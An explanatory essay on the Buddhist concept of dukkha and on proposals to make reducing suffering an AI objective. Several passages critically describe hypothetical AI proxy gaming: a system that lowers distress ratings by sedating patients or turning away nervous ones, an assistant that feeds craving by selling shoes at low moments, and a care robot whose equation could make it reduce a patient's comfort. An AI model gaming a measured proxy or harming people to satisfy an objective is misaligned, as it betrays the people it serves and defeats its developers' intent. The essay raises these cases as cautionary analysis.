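# Reducing suffering (dukkha) as a goal for AI, and how it can fail

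## What do Buddhists mean by suffering?

Dukkha is a Pali word usually translated into English as "suffering", and ending it is the central aim of Buddhism. Buddhism is a family of religious and philosophical traditions that go back to Gautama, an Indian teacher of around 450 BCE whose followers call him the Buddha, "the awakened one". As AI systems grow more capable, people have begun to ask what goals they should have, and reducing suffering is an obvious candidate. The Buddhist account makes this goal harder to define because it traces dukkha largely to how a mind responds to its experience. Nobody can infer that response from a person's circumstances alone.

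The Buddha's followers passed on his teachings by word of mouth and wrote them down only several centuries after his death, in languages he probably did not speak. Scholars still argue over how much of the record comes from him, but Buddhist schools agree on the main outline.

### The four noble truths

The usual starting point is the Buddha's first sermon, which he gave to five monks in a deer park near Varanasi. In Piyadassi's translation of the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, he begins by warning the monks off two extremes, indulgence in sense pleasure and self-mortification, and offers a middle path between them. He then sets out four "noble truths":

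1. *Suffering.* Birth, aging, sickness and death are dukkha. So are meeting what one dislikes, parting from what one likes and not getting what one wants.
2. *Its origin.* Dukkha comes from craving (taṇhā, literally "thirst").
3. *Its cessation.* Dukkha ends when craving ends completely.
4. *The path.* An eightfold training leads there: right understanding, thought, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

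In the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, the Buddha sums up his list of sufferings by saying that the "five aggregates subject to grasping" are dukkha. The aggregates are the body and four kinds of mental event (feeling, perception, volition and consciousness), and Buddhists hold that a person consists of nothing more. Dukkha therefore covers much more than pain, and "suffering" is a rough translation. Thanissaro prefers "stress" in his translation of the sutta, while many scholars prefer "unsatisfactoriness". One derivation traces the word to "standing badly", and another to a badly fitting axle hole, which makes for a bumpy ride. Buddhists traditionally sort dukkha into pain, the instability of pleasure, and the unsatisfactoriness of conditioned existence, meaning a life in which everything depends on other things and passes away.

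The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Buddha* describes dukkha as existential suffering, meaning the frustration, alienation and despair that come from experiencing impermanence. A person can suffer in this sense without feeling miserable at every moment, and can thoroughly enjoy a dinner with friends. But much of the evening's meaning comes from its place in a story that seems open-ended, and knowing that everyone at the table will die undermines that meaning.

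The Buddha also assigns a different task to each of the four noble truths: to fully understand suffering, eradicate its origin, realize its cessation and develop the path. The origin to be eradicated is craving, and dukkha ends as a consequence. Summarizing the sermon as "reduce suffering" therefore changes the instruction slightly.

### Craving, attachment and aversion

In the sermon the Buddha names three cravings: for sense pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. Translators differ over the third. Piyadassi adds "self-annihilation" as a gloss, Thanissaro has "non-becoming", and Bodhi, in another version of the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, has "extermination". In all of these translations, the wish to be rid of existence is one of the causes of dukkha. Each craving is a demand that experience change or stay as it is.

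Craving in this sense is narrower than wanting. Tradition holds that the Buddha taught for 45 years after his awakening, which he could hardly have done if liberation had removed every motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "desire" and "aversion" here mean motives colored by ignorance. An awakened person still acts for reasons, but without assuming an "I" to whom the outcome matters. The two kinds of motive may look much the same from the outside, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce only the kind colored by ignorance.

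Another early discourse, *An Analysis of Dependent Co-arising*, describes a chain of twelve conditions that includes craving. The part closest to everyday psychology starts when the senses make contact with something. Contact gives rise to feeling, feeling to craving, and craving to attachment (upādāna, also translated "clinging"). Attachment leads to becoming, then birth, and finally aging, death and sorrow. The Buddha lists four objects of attachment: sense pleasures, views, habits and practices, and a doctrine of self. On this account, someone who lies awake over an argument about tax policy is suffering from attachment to views, just as a glutton suffers from attachment to sense pleasures.

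Ignorance is the first link in the chain, and here it means specifically not knowing the four noble truths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern scholars have established that the full list of twelve links is a later compilation, though the rough order from ignorance through attachment to suffering probably goes back to the Buddha.

Aversion, or pushing away the unpleasant, is the counterpart of craving for the pleasant. Buddhists call attraction, aversion and indifference the "three poisons". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, people try to prolong whatever seems to confirm their sense of self, push away whatever seems to threaten it, and ignore the rest. Indifference is close to ignorance, since people do not see clearly what doesn't interest them.

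### The two arrows

Suffering can come from the reaction to pain as well as from the pain itself. The Buddha's best-known illustration of this is a comparison in a short discourse, *The Arrow*. When pain strikes an untrained person, he grieves, laments and beats his breast. He feels two pains, one bodily and one mental, as if someone had shot him with one arrow and then another. A trained follower feels only the bodily pain.

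Two patients have blood drawn, and the sting is about the same for both. One has dreaded the appointment for days. She stiffens, thinks "I can't bear this", broods about it on the drive home, and decides to skip the next test. The other patient notices the sting and then notices that it has stopped. In the Buddha's terms, the sting is the first arrow, and the dread, stiffening and brooding are the second. A numbing cream would remove the sting but might leave the dread intact.

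The Buddha adds that the untrained person, after resisting the pain, turns to sensual pleasure because he knows no other escape from painful feeling. He then develops a passion for the pleasure, which will also pass. The anxious patient who stops for cake on the way home has done nothing wrong, but she has strengthened the habit of using treats to escape pain. The trained follower knows another way to escape it, so he doesn't need the treat.

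The comparison is persuasive for a needle but less obviously right for a severe burn, where the sensation and the resistance to it may be almost inseparable. The Buddha makes no exception in the discourse for pain of that kind. He also uses the word dukkha ambiguously. In the first sermon, sickness is dukkha without qualification, but in *The Arrow*, a trained follower who still feels bodily pain is free of suffering. Anyone who sets out to reduce dukkha therefore has to decide whether the first arrow, bodily pain, counts. If it does, a painkiller reduces dukkha directly. Otherwise, it helps only to the extent that the patient would have resisted the pain.

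### Non-self, rebirth and liberation

Buddhists trace craving to a mistake about what a person is. According to the teaching of non-self (anattā), a person is only a stream of physical and mental events, each causing others, with no permanent self that owns the body or has the experiences.

The Buddha gives one argument for this in *The Five (Brethren)*. If the body were the self, a person could say "let my body be thus" and it would be so, but the body falls ill whatever anyone wishes. An obvious objection is that a self need not have complete control over itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repairs the argument with the principle, accepted by some Indian philosophers, that nothing can operate on itself, just as a knife cannot cut itself. If the self were what controls a person, it could then never seek to change its own state. But people can want to change any state of body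 or mind, so none of those states is the self. A second argument is that a self would have to last through several lives, and no part of a person does.

Both arguments also have to assume that a person consists only of the five aggregates. Some modern interpreters think the Buddha did not rule out a self outside all experience, but classical Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and non-Buddhist, took him to deny the self altogether.

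Later Buddhists said that "person," like "chariot," is a convenient name for parts in a certain arrangement. The name is useful because, for example, someone who identifies with the person she will be in thirty years is less likely to smoke. But people suffer when they take the name too seriously and think it refers to an owner, to whom loss, aging and death are an affront.

Rebirth is the traditional teaching that beings who have not reached liberation are born again after death, in circumstances that depend on their past actions. This seems to conflict with non-self, since without a self it is unclear what passes from one life to the next. The Buddhist answer is that nothing does. One series of events causes the next, and the later person is neither the same as the earlier one nor different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as consistent but grants that it is hard to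 believe. The Buddha seems to have meant rebirth literally, since he taught it to advanced monks as well as to lay people who might have needed a reason to behave. A fair number of Western Buddhists today leave rebirth out, as some East Asian Buddhists did in earlier centuries. Naturalized Buddhism is Buddhist thought without rebirth and other claims that conflict with natural science. Whether to accept rebirth matters a good deal, because if it is real, death does not end dukkha.

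Liberation, or nirvana, ends dukkha. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha (c. 500s B.C.E.)* describes nirvana as mainly a state of mind without any of the causes of rebirth and suffering, and one compatible with having a body. In the *Itivuttaka*, a collection of his sayings, the Buddha distinguishes nirvana "with residue left" from nirvana with none. A person who has reached the first kind is still alive, has working senses and "feels pleasure and pain", but no longer has attachment, hate or delusion. She would presumably still wince at a needle, and a pain questionnaire might not distinguish her from anyone else.

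### Whose dukkha?

Early Buddhism, as the Pali texts preserve it, is mainly a path for ending dukkha in one's own experience. Most serious practitioners in the Theravāda, the school that predominates in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, still aim to become arahants, people who are liberated and will not be reborn. The Mahāyāna began in India and is now the main form of Buddhism in China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam. Its practitioners vow to become Buddhas to free all beings, and a person on this path is called a bodhisattva. In mature Mahāyāna teaching, Buddhas continue this work after they die, until every sentient being is liberated.

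Mahāyāna writers accused the older schools of caring only for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be unfair, since Theravāda Buddhists also train in lovingkindness and compassion, and the discourse on lovingkindness is among their most often recited scriptures. Still, the two traditions differ in aim. An AI system meant to reduce other people's dukkha would have a task similar to the bodhisattva's, and the early texts offer less guidance on that than on working on one's own mind.

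Scholars disagree about which ethical theory Buddhist ethics fits. Damien Keown reads Theravāda ethics as a virtue ethics close to Aristotle's, while Charles Goodman reads Buddhist ethics as a form of consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong because of their results. Others, including Charles Hallisey and Jay Garfield, think it is a mistake to look for a single theory.

### From an aim to an objective

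An AI system's objective, in the technical sense, is what its developers build or train it to bring about. They often write it as a quantity to raise or lower. A chess program might maximize its chance of winning, and a delivery company's routing software might minimize total driving time. Developers of many current systems train them on examples and ratings instead of writing the objective as a formula, and what a system ends up pursuing can differ from what they intended.

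A computer can't check dukkha as easily as a win at chess, so a developer would need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. For the blood test, the proxy might be a distress rating from 0 to 10 that patients give as they leave. A proxy like this works fairly well when there is only light pressure to improve it. A clinic that wants lower ratings will probably hire gentler nurses and shorten the wait, which will make its patients better off.

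Strong optimization searches much more widely for ways to improve the quantity, so it can find ones that nobody intended. Sedating every patient or turning away the nervous ones would lower the ratings. You can't tell from the ratings alone that these are cheating, and a system that searches harder than the clinic's manager will find more ways to cheat.

Buddhists who seek to end suffering also commit to rules of conduct. Lay Buddhists undertake precepts against killing, stealing and lying, and monks and nuns live under stricter rules. The sermon describes the end of craving as the result of long training in conduct and attention. An AI objective to reduce dukkha includes neither the rules nor the training unless someone adds them.

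## How has suffering reduction been proposed as a goal for AI?

Writers who want AI to reduce suffering disagree about whether that goal should guide people or the AI system itself. Some treat it as a test for people to apply before they use a technology, which doesn't require the system to pursue any goal. Others want the goal to motivate the system, and one group of researchers has included other people's distress in an equation for a machine to minimize. As the goal is built more directly into the system, someone has to define suffering more exactly.

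### A test for people who use AI

Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom proposed the test in an essay for MIT Technology Review. He argues that most guidelines for ethical AI come from Western countries and rely on Western values such as autonomy and individual rights. In Buddhistdoor's *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, he cites an inventory that had counted 167 AI ethics guidelines by April 2020.

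Hongladarom starts instead from the assumption that all sentient beings want to avoid pain. In a passage that also appears in *What can Islam and Buddhism teach us about the ethics*, he concludes that people should use facial recognition only if someone can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. Everyone's suffering counts, including that of people who never deal with the system directly. Suppose a city wants to use facial recognition cameras to find missing children. It would have to weigh the benefit of getting a child home within two hours against the harm to a man who now stays away from protests because the cameras might identify him, even though he isn't a user of the system.

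This is stricter than asking people to avoid harm, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the technology. A harmless chess program would fail the test unless the pleasure of playing counts as well-being. Hongladarom's argument doesn't quite support that strictness. He takes the Buddha to teach that an action is good *if* it leads to freedom from suffering, and infers that any ethical use of AI *must* aim to reduce suffering. But the teaching, as he states it, allows actions to be good for other reasons. Still, the test has a practical advantage over the more ambitious proposals, because a city council can argue about the cameras, hear from the man who avoids protests and change its mind without agreeing on a definition of dukkha.

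A technology could also pass the test by giving people whatever they want, and Buddhists have reason to be uneasy about that. Promta and Himma (2008), in *Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective*, ask whether there is a legitimate purpose for creating AI and set out how Buddhist teaching would answer. One way to judge a purpose, based on the second noble truth, is to ask whether the AI feeds craving or helps people let go of it.

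A shopping assistant that learns when its user feels low and offers her shoes at that moment feeds her craving. She may feel better for an hour, but she is strengthening the habit of shopping when she feels low. An assistant that helped her notice the low mood before she opened the shop would probably sell fewer shoes, but it would weaken the habit.

### Stress as the driver of intelligence

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) define intelligence in terms of suffering. The team includes Thomas Doctor, a scholar of Buddhism, and Michael Levin, a biologist. They start from the way living things keep themselves near a set point, as a body does with its temperature. They define "stress" as the difference between an agent's current state and its desired state, and offer the word as a translation of dukkha. "Care" is concern for relieving stress, and "intelligence"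 is the capacity to identify and seek that relief.

On these definitions, even a bacterium cares about the sugar in its immediate surroundings. A dog cares about more, but probably not about anything that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work toward goals that lie beyond their own deaths. Doctor and colleagues use the term "cognitive light cone" for how far the largest goals an agent can pursue extend in space and time. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events it can affect or be affected by.

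A bodhisattva vows to free all beings, which makes the range of her care unlimited. The vow does not extend her physical reach, so Doctor and colleagues draw the states she can reach as a small cone inside a boundless sphere of care. Because they link intelligence to care, they present the vow as a design principle for AI.

They also suggest how an agent might come to work on stress that isn't its own. A self-regulating system has sensors that monitor its own condition, and turning some of them outward could bring the condition of others into the same feedback loop. Cells already do something like this. Channels called gap junctions connect neighboring cells in a tissue, and when one cell is injured, a surge of calcium can spread through these channels to the rest. Because nothing in the calcium marks which cell was injured, the others respond as they would to their own injury, acting no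 less selfishly but for a larger self that includes their neighbors.

In AI, the nearest equivalents of stress are quantities that engineers already use. A loss function measures how far a program's output is from the expected output, and training reduces it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, Doctor and colleagues equate stress with negative reward. These equivalents make the proposal easy to connect to existing methods, but they also show how little the definition requires. An image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog has a high loss, and few people would say it suffers.

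The link between care and intelligence is also largely a matter of definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to find and relieve stress, an agent that sets out to relieve more stress has more scope for intelligence. But it doesn't yet have the ability, just as someone who vows to cure every disease doesn't learn any medicine by doing so.

A wide range of concern does not make an agent kind. Doctor and colleagues themselves raise the hardest case, that of Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, who wants to prevent every being from awakening. His concern is as universal as the bodhisattva's. They reply that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and modifying than transforming them. This is doubtful, because to stop everyone from awakening, Māra would have to notice each person who was getting close and work out what would distract that person.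 An AI with a very wide light cone could resemble either figure, so its designers would have to add the aim of relieving suffering separately.

### Other people's distress in an equation

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, take up the idea under the name "boundless care" and give it a mathematical form. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an organism keeps a model of the world, predicts what it will sense, and both revises the model and acts so that its predictions come out right. The quantity it keeps low is called free energy. Written as an average, their version is:

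$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(o \mid s,w,\gamma_w) - \ln p(s,w \mid u) - \ln p(u)\big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $o$ is what the system observes, such as a patient's face, words and comfort rating.
- $s$ is the system's own state, and $w$ is the well-being of others.
- $u$ is a policy, meaning a course of action open to the system.
- $q(s,w,u)$ is the system's current belief: the probability it gives to each combination of the three.
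- $p(u)$ is the probability of each policy before any observation comes in.
- $p(s,w \mid u)$ is what the model predicts for the system and for others under each policy.
- $p(o \mid s,w,\gamma_w)$ is how probable the observations would be if $s$ and $w$ had particular values.
- $\gamma_w$ is a precision, or degree of confidence, attached to signals about others' well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues set it higher for distress.

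The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ stands for an average over every combination of $s$, $w$ and $u$, weighted by how probable the system takes each one to be. A standard rearrangement makes the result easier to read:

$$F_{\text{care}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(s,w,u)\,\|\,p(s,w,u \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

The first part measures how far the system's beliefs are from the ones its model and observations support, and it is zero when they match. The second part is surprise, which is large when the model gave the observations a low probability. The system can reduce the first part by improving its beliefs, but it has to act or change its model to reduce the second.

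For example, suppose a care robot expects a patient's comfort to be about 8 out of 10, with a precision of 1, and she reports a 3. If we ignore policies and assume all uncertainty is normally distributed, then with $\gamma_w$ at 1 the robot's best estimate of her comfort is 5.5, halfway between what it expected and what she reported. Raising $\gamma_w$ to 4 gives her report more weight and lowers the estimate to 4.0. The remaining surprise rises from about 7.5 to about 11.0, so the robot has more to gain from raising her comfort to 8.

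The robot in this example is benevolent only because its model expects an 8. The equation would also allow a model that expects a 2. Her report of 3 would then hardly be surprising, and the robot would reduce its free energy by making her slightly less comfortable. In active inference, a system's preferences take the form of expectations, so someone has to build in the expectation that other beings will do well. A high $\gamma_w$ only makes the system attentive to distress, and a cruel system could be attentive to distress too.

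Laukkonen and colleagues would not rely on this equation alone. They want a system to have benevolent goals at many timescales, so that it can recognize when some suffering is a natural part of a longer aim, as it is in raising a child. They also warn against "dumb compassion", the urge to help without insight into what causes the distress. By that standard the equation is not enough on its own, since it has a variable for well-being but none for craving. They add a separate parameter for holding goals loosely. They offer the mathematics as an illustration, and their reported tests prompted an existing language model rather than a system built on the equation.

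### Wanting without craving

In the Buddhist sense, a gap between what someone wants and what she has becomes dukkha when she craves, or demands that the gap close. Suppose two adults learning the violin play equally badly and both want to play Bach. One finds the practice absorbing and laughs at her wrong notes. The other takes each wrong note as proof that she has wasted her life. Both are equally far from what they want, but only the second suffers much from it, because she demands that the gap close.

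It is less clear whether there can be dukkha without a gap. A man who has exactly the house and marriage he hoped for may still lie awake afraid of losing them. Doctor and colleagues could answer that he really wants a house and marriage that last forever, so there is still a gap. That answer seems fair, but it doesn't address the cheerful violinist, who has a gap and doesn't suffer from it.

Their own account of the bodhisattva makes the problem clearer. They accept that growing intelligence can never bring lasting peace, because a wider light cone brings more problems into view. The bodhisattva takes on this endless project, so she has the largest gap of any agent in the framework. If the gap were dukkha, she would also suffer the most, yet they describe her as taking on the project gladly, without disappointment or fear.

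Something besides the gap must explain the difference. *Building Bodhisattvas*, a Buddhistdoor essay by a member of the same team, comes close to identifying it by connecting stress to the mistaken perception that things have a fixed identity. A system that understood emptiness, the Mahāyāna teaching that nothing exists independently of other things, would still notice and respond to each stress, but with a kind of peace.

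In *Engineering Compassion*, the systems designer Ty Sullberg makes a similar point in engineering terms, listing equanimity among the qualities a compassionate AI would need. By this he means that the system registers stress without making its own stability depend on relieving it. He is describing the helper, but the same distinction applies to the person being helped. Doctor and colleagues define only the size of the gap, but an objective aimed at dukkha would also need to include, at least, how much the person's stability depends on closing it.

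A hungry child suffers from the gap between what they want and what they have, so stress is a good guide to their suffering. But the happy violinist, a scientist with an unsolved problem, and anyone with a long ambition can have such a gap without suffering from it. A machine that treated every gap as suffering would try to relieve these people of something they may not want to lose, either by granting the wish or by removing it. If it mostly granted wishes, it would be a very capable version of the shopping assistant.

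### Can compassion be programmed?

M. J. Crockett, a psychologist and Buddhist practitioner, objects to the whole project, so a better definition would not resolve the objection. In the December 2026 essay *What AI Can't Know*, Crockett argues that compassion cannot be programmed because people learn ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships, "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett describes lying in the grass under aspens with a teacher, Roshi Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Nobody will be able to lie in the grass with a digital Halifax, even if a company one day builds one.

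According to Crockett, Anthropic is consulting Buddhist scholars about how to train its Claude models, and a growing number of startups and nonprofits want to build Buddhist ethics into AI. Crockett understands the appeal, since people are forgetful and rash, while a machine can quote any scripture at any hour. But Buddhist teachers tend to answer questions about goodness with more questions, and Crockett came to see the search for perfect right answers as a form of grasping. On that view, a company that hopes to find the correct moral code and build it into AI has misunderstood Buddhist ethics. Crockett also worries about how this hope affects people, and asked in a symposium talk why they now expect so much of machines and so little of themselves and each other (Ross, 2026, *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*).

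A defender can grant that a machine may never feel compassion. Sullberg points out that hospitals, public libraries and building codes all extend people's care without experiencing it. A rule about fire exits saves people its writers never met. An AI system could likewise reduce suffering without being compassionate, if its makers described well enough what it should do. Sullberg claims to capture only the features that distinguish compassion from its imitations, not compassion itself. Besides equanimity, he asks that the system exclude no class of beings in advance, and that it recognize who is suffering and what they actually need. The requirement to exclude no class is a more modest version of the bodhisattva's vow, since it doesn't require the machine to calculate anything about infinitely many beings.

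This answers the claim that only a compassionate being can relieve suffering, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about knowledge. People writing a fire code can work out in advance how wide a door must be, because smoke and crowds behave in much the same way in every building. Dukkha depends on how a particular person takes what happens to her, and a good teacher often learns that by knowing her for years. Sullberg requires the system to recognize what people need, not what it assumes they need, and this takes the skill that Crockett thinks people pass on only in person. Language models may turn out to have much of it, since they can talk with someone at length and ask what is wrong. Sullberg concedes, though, that so far "we can barely specify stress".

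## Which of the three kinds of dukkha could an AI reduce?

An AI could probably reduce pain a great deal, but it could do less about the way pleasure turns into suffering. Buddhists also recognize a third kind of dukkha, which runs through all conditioned existence. An AI would struggle even to tell whether it had reduced this kind, because most people don't notice it in themselves.

This division comes from a very short early discourse. In Dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, an online edition of one of the main Pali collections, a wanderer asks Sāriputta, a leading disciple of the Buddha, what people mean by "suffering". Sāriputta names three kinds and says that the eightfold path leads to a full understanding of them. He doesn't define them, so readers have relied on commentaries, such as Buddhaghosa's from the fifth century:

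- *Plain pain* (dukkha-dukkhatā) is painful feeling, whether bodily or mental.
- *The suffering of change* (vipariṇāma-dukkhatā) belongs to pleasant feeling, which brings suffering when it ends.
- *Conditioned suffering* (saṅkhāra-dukkhatā) belongs to everything that depends on causes, because all such things arise and pass away.

*Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics* (Harris, 2014) distinguishes ordinary pain from the other two kinds of dukkha by its cause. Pain comes with having senses, and early texts describe even the Buddha as ill and hurt by a splinter. The suffering of change and conditioned suffering arise from craving and ignorance, so they end with liberation. An AI can relieve much of a person's pain by changing her body or circumstances, but the other two kinds depend on how her mind works.

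### Plain pain

Suppose a bus driver's back has hurt for eleven years, and three doctors have found nothing on her scans. An AI system compares her records with those of several million other patients, finds a trapped nerve and recommends an operation. Her pain falls from about 7 out of 10 to 1.

Poverty relief belongs here too, since hunger, cold and untreated infections all hurt. An AI could help find the families who need food or spot a crop disease early. Most of the data needed to measure success already exist, such as pain ratings, hours of sleep, doses of painkillers, missed meals and child deaths. These measures can also be checked against one another. For example, if the driver rates her pain at 1 but still can't bend down to tie her shoes, her doctor will ask why.

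Harris counts mental pain such as grief, frustration and embarrassment as plain pain, and no operation can remove it. Much mental pain is also the second of the Buddha's two arrows, which comes from craving. So even to reduce plain pain, an AI would have to start working on craving once it went beyond medicine and food.

It is also unclear whether the target should be a distress rating of zero. In *The Arrow*, a trained follower feels only bodily pain, but Harris points to other texts that suggest otherwise. In one, the Buddha hesitates to teach because teaching fools would be "wearying and troublesome", and Mahāyāna writers describe bodhisattvas as pained by others' suffering. If those texts are right, someone who had completed the path might still rate their distress above zero.

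The texts also disagree about the boundary between plain pain and the suffering of change. Strictly, the pain someone feels when a pleasure ends is plain pain, but some writers call it the suffering of change. The fourth-century philosopher Asaṅga, for example, classes parting from what one likes as suffering of change. An AI that kept a separate total for each kind would need a rule to avoid counting a widower's grief twice.

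### The suffering of change

The driver's first mornings without pain are wonderful. After a few months she hardly notices them, but she has started to test her back before she gets out of bed. A twinge on a Friday spoils the weekend, and she turns down a visit to her sister because the flight might bring the pain back. Her back is fine, but she is afraid of losing the relief the operation gave her.

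In a passage Harris quotes, the philosopher Vasubandhu writes that a pleasant feeling is pleasant when it arises and while it lasts, but suffering when it changes. The pleasure itself isn't at fault, and the Buddha said he could enjoy more of it in meditation than a king could in his palace. A system that tried to reduce the suffering of change by reducing pleasure would misapply the teaching.

Harris finds two complaints about pleasure in the early texts, and an AI could do much more about one than the other. One complaint is that pleasant things are hard to get, hard to keep and bound to end. After a king named Bhaddiya became a monk, other monks overheard him saying "what bliss" as he meditated and assumed he was dreaming of his old riches. He explained that as a king he had constantly feared for his wealth despite his guards, and that only now was his mind at ease. Harris remarks that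 the story does not rule out that Bhaddiya would have slept soundly if he had commanded invincible magical golems.

A capable AI could catch a driver's relapse early and arrange her savings so that she could take a month off work without losing her flat. In a second-century poem by Aśvaghoṣa, the prince who will become the Buddha turns away from a roomful of courtesans, but says he would enjoy such things if there were no old age, disease or death. An AI that greatly slowed aging would weaken his objection but not remove it, since even a very long pleasure ends.

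The other complaint is about the mind that enjoys pleasure. Later in the same poem, the Buddha says that pleasures satisfy a man full of desires no better than firewood satisfies a fire. An early discourse describes a leper who scratches his sores and burns them over hot coals, which gives him some enjoyment but makes the sores worse. Harris argues that this enjoyment is itself a kind of suffering, not a good that later harm outweighs. If that holds for pleasure in general, an AI that guarded Bhaddiya's treasure forever would only have prolonged this kind of suffering. Granting wishes could not cure the suffering of change, and bliss produced directly in the brain probably would not either.

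The leper is a convincing picture of a gambling addict, but much less so of someone who enjoys getting out of bed without pain. Harris grants that a philosophical discussion or an evening at the theater doesn't obviously increase craving. A Buddhist can reply that these pleasures also contain some dissatisfaction, too subtle to notice. That is hard to test, because the person enjoying them will deny it. But the milder claim that people who cling to pleasures suffer when those pleasures end is enough to explain the driver's spoiled weekends.

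Happiness ratings would mislead a system here, because they would be highest in the weeks just after the operation, when she was becoming attached to her new comfort. Her reaction when a comfort ends would be better evidence. Suppose her pain returns at 4 out of 10 for a week in March, and again the following March. The first time, she stays in bed and cancels everything, but the second time she swears, takes a tablet and drives her route. The pain is the same, but she suffers less from losing her comfort. To collect this evidence, a system would have to follow people for years, through real losses that it would otherwise try to prevent. If questionnaires could measure craving well enough, it could use those instead.

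The system might help her notice that she is checking her back again and suggest that she visit her sister anyway, roughly as a good physiotherapist would. This could make the change easier, but she herself would have to stop treating a comfortable back as something she is entitled to.

### Conditioned suffering

Two years later, the driver is halfway along her route. Nothing hurts, and she is neither happy nor worried. If someone asked how much she was suffering, she would say "not at all", but Buddhists would say that she still has conditioned suffering. The commentators look for it in neutral feelings like hers because neither of the other two kinds is present there to obscure it. Tibetan Buddhists call it "all-pervasive" suffering, and Study Buddhism's *All-Pervasive Suffering* gives an explanation in which the three kinds match unhappy, happy and neutral feeling.

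Harris draws two reasons from the commentaries for counting a neutral feeling as suffering. The first is that the feeling is unstable. The driver's calm depends on many things she doesn't control, including the discs in her spine, the bus company's finances and the motorist in the next lane. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you. The second is that the driver's mind still contains the tendencies that produce suffering, which Asaṅga describes as seeds that ripen into anger, craving and jealousy. When a cyclist cuts in front of the bus, she is furious within a second. The Tibetan commentator Tsongkhapa calls conditioned suffering the root of the other two kinds, and says that even in painless moments countless sufferings are about to arise.

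In his fourth- or fifth-century commentary on the *Treasury of the Abhidharma*, Vasubandhu explains why so few people complain of this kind of dukkha. He compares ordinary people to the palm of the hand, where an eyelash goes unnoticed, and the wise to the eye, where the same eyelash is painful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu*, Tibetan and East Asian Buddhists still use the commentary as their main source on non-Mahāyāna philosophy.

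If Vasubandhu is right, self-reports are nearly useless for measuring conditioned suffering. The driver on her Tuesday and a liberated person would both say that they were not suffering, though the driver would have conditioned suffering that she doesn't notice. Access to Insight's notes to another discourse on the three kinds link conditioned suffering especially to the indifference of people who don't understand suffering and so are not moved by it. Reports could even move in the wrong direction. If the driver took up meditation and began to notice how insecure her calm was, she might report more suffering than before, though a Buddhist teacher would probably see this as progress.

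Conditioned suffering could be a kind of vulnerability, meaning the chance that pain will come and that the person will take it badly. This is one answer to the objection that suffering nobody feels isn't suffering, since a person can be vulnerable without feeling it. Insurers already estimate part of this risk, such as the chance that someone will fall ill or lose her job, and an AI could estimate it better and reduce it. But on this reading conditioned suffering is only pain that hasn't happened yet, so a system that already counted future pain wouldn't need to count conditioned suffering separately.

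Harris leans toward a stronger reading, on which it also involves a free-floating anxiety about existing in such a world. He illustrates the difference with a friend who won't leave an abusive partner because the quiet weeks are pleasant. One can answer that the quiet weeks aren't really enjoyable, since the fear of more violence contaminates them. This is persuasive because the friend probably *is* afraid during those weeks. The driver doesn't seem to be afraid of anything on her Tuesday. To believe that her position is similar, one has to trust people who have trained their attention for years and report finding the unease in themselves. Their reports are some evidence, but the training may have produced the unease.

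It would also be hard to compare people who are supposed to be free of it with everyone else, because researchers would have trouble finding any who would admit to being free. Calvin Baker notes in *Buddhism and effective altruism* that most Buddhist circles consider it taboo to disclose one's attainments, because monks have reason to fear that people would use false claims to gain power.

So an AI could make the driver's life more secure, but her life would still depend on causes. The AI would be one more thing she depended on, and she could lose it to a power cut or a price increase. In the traditional view, only liberation ends conditioned suffering.

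### The samsaric futility problem

Baker, a philosopher who works on Buddhism and ethics, argues that under traditional Buddhist assumptions, ordinary help never addresses the causes of dukkha. He calls this the samsaric futility problem, after saṃsāra, the cycle of rebirth. He is criticizing effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, but his argument applies equally to an AI that cures back pain.

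Baker's argument starts from the claims that dukkha outweighs the good in saṃsāra overall and that delusion about the nature of reality keeps beings there. A mosquito net may save a child from malaria and give her a better life, but when she dies she will be reborn and face dukkha again, because the net did nothing about her delusion. The same is true of a just or even perfect society, since the gods in Buddhist heavens also eventually die and are reborn elsewhere. Baker concludes that help is ineffective in the long run if it doesn't bring anyone closer to awakening.

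The tradition's own stories seem to contradict this. In one of the best known, the Buddha-to-be finds a starving tigress about to eat her cubs and offers her his own body. Buddhists admire this act, which would be strange if such help were futile. Baker answers that acts like this train compassion in the person who performs them, and so are part of the long preparation for teaching others. The tigress benefits too, but she remains in saṃsāra. Baker points out that once the Buddha was awakened, he spent decades teaching rather than feeding the hungry or offering his body to another animal.

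Pain relief is still worthwhile, even when more suffering follows. Baker accepts that its benefits are real, though they don't last. It makes sense to take a tablet for today's headache even though there will be another one next month. The operation likewise spares the driver more years like the eleven bad ones she has had, whatever happens after her death.

Relief can also serve the longer aim. Baker's ideal Buddhist society meets everyone's needs for food, health and safety, partly so that people who want to practice can do so. Someone who can't sit for five minutes without pain will find it hard to learn meditation. Baker doubts that a Buddhist community with limited money should concentrate on health and poverty, because others already spend billions on them and its contribution would add little. That reasoning might not apply to an AI that could cheaply do this work and also support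 practice.

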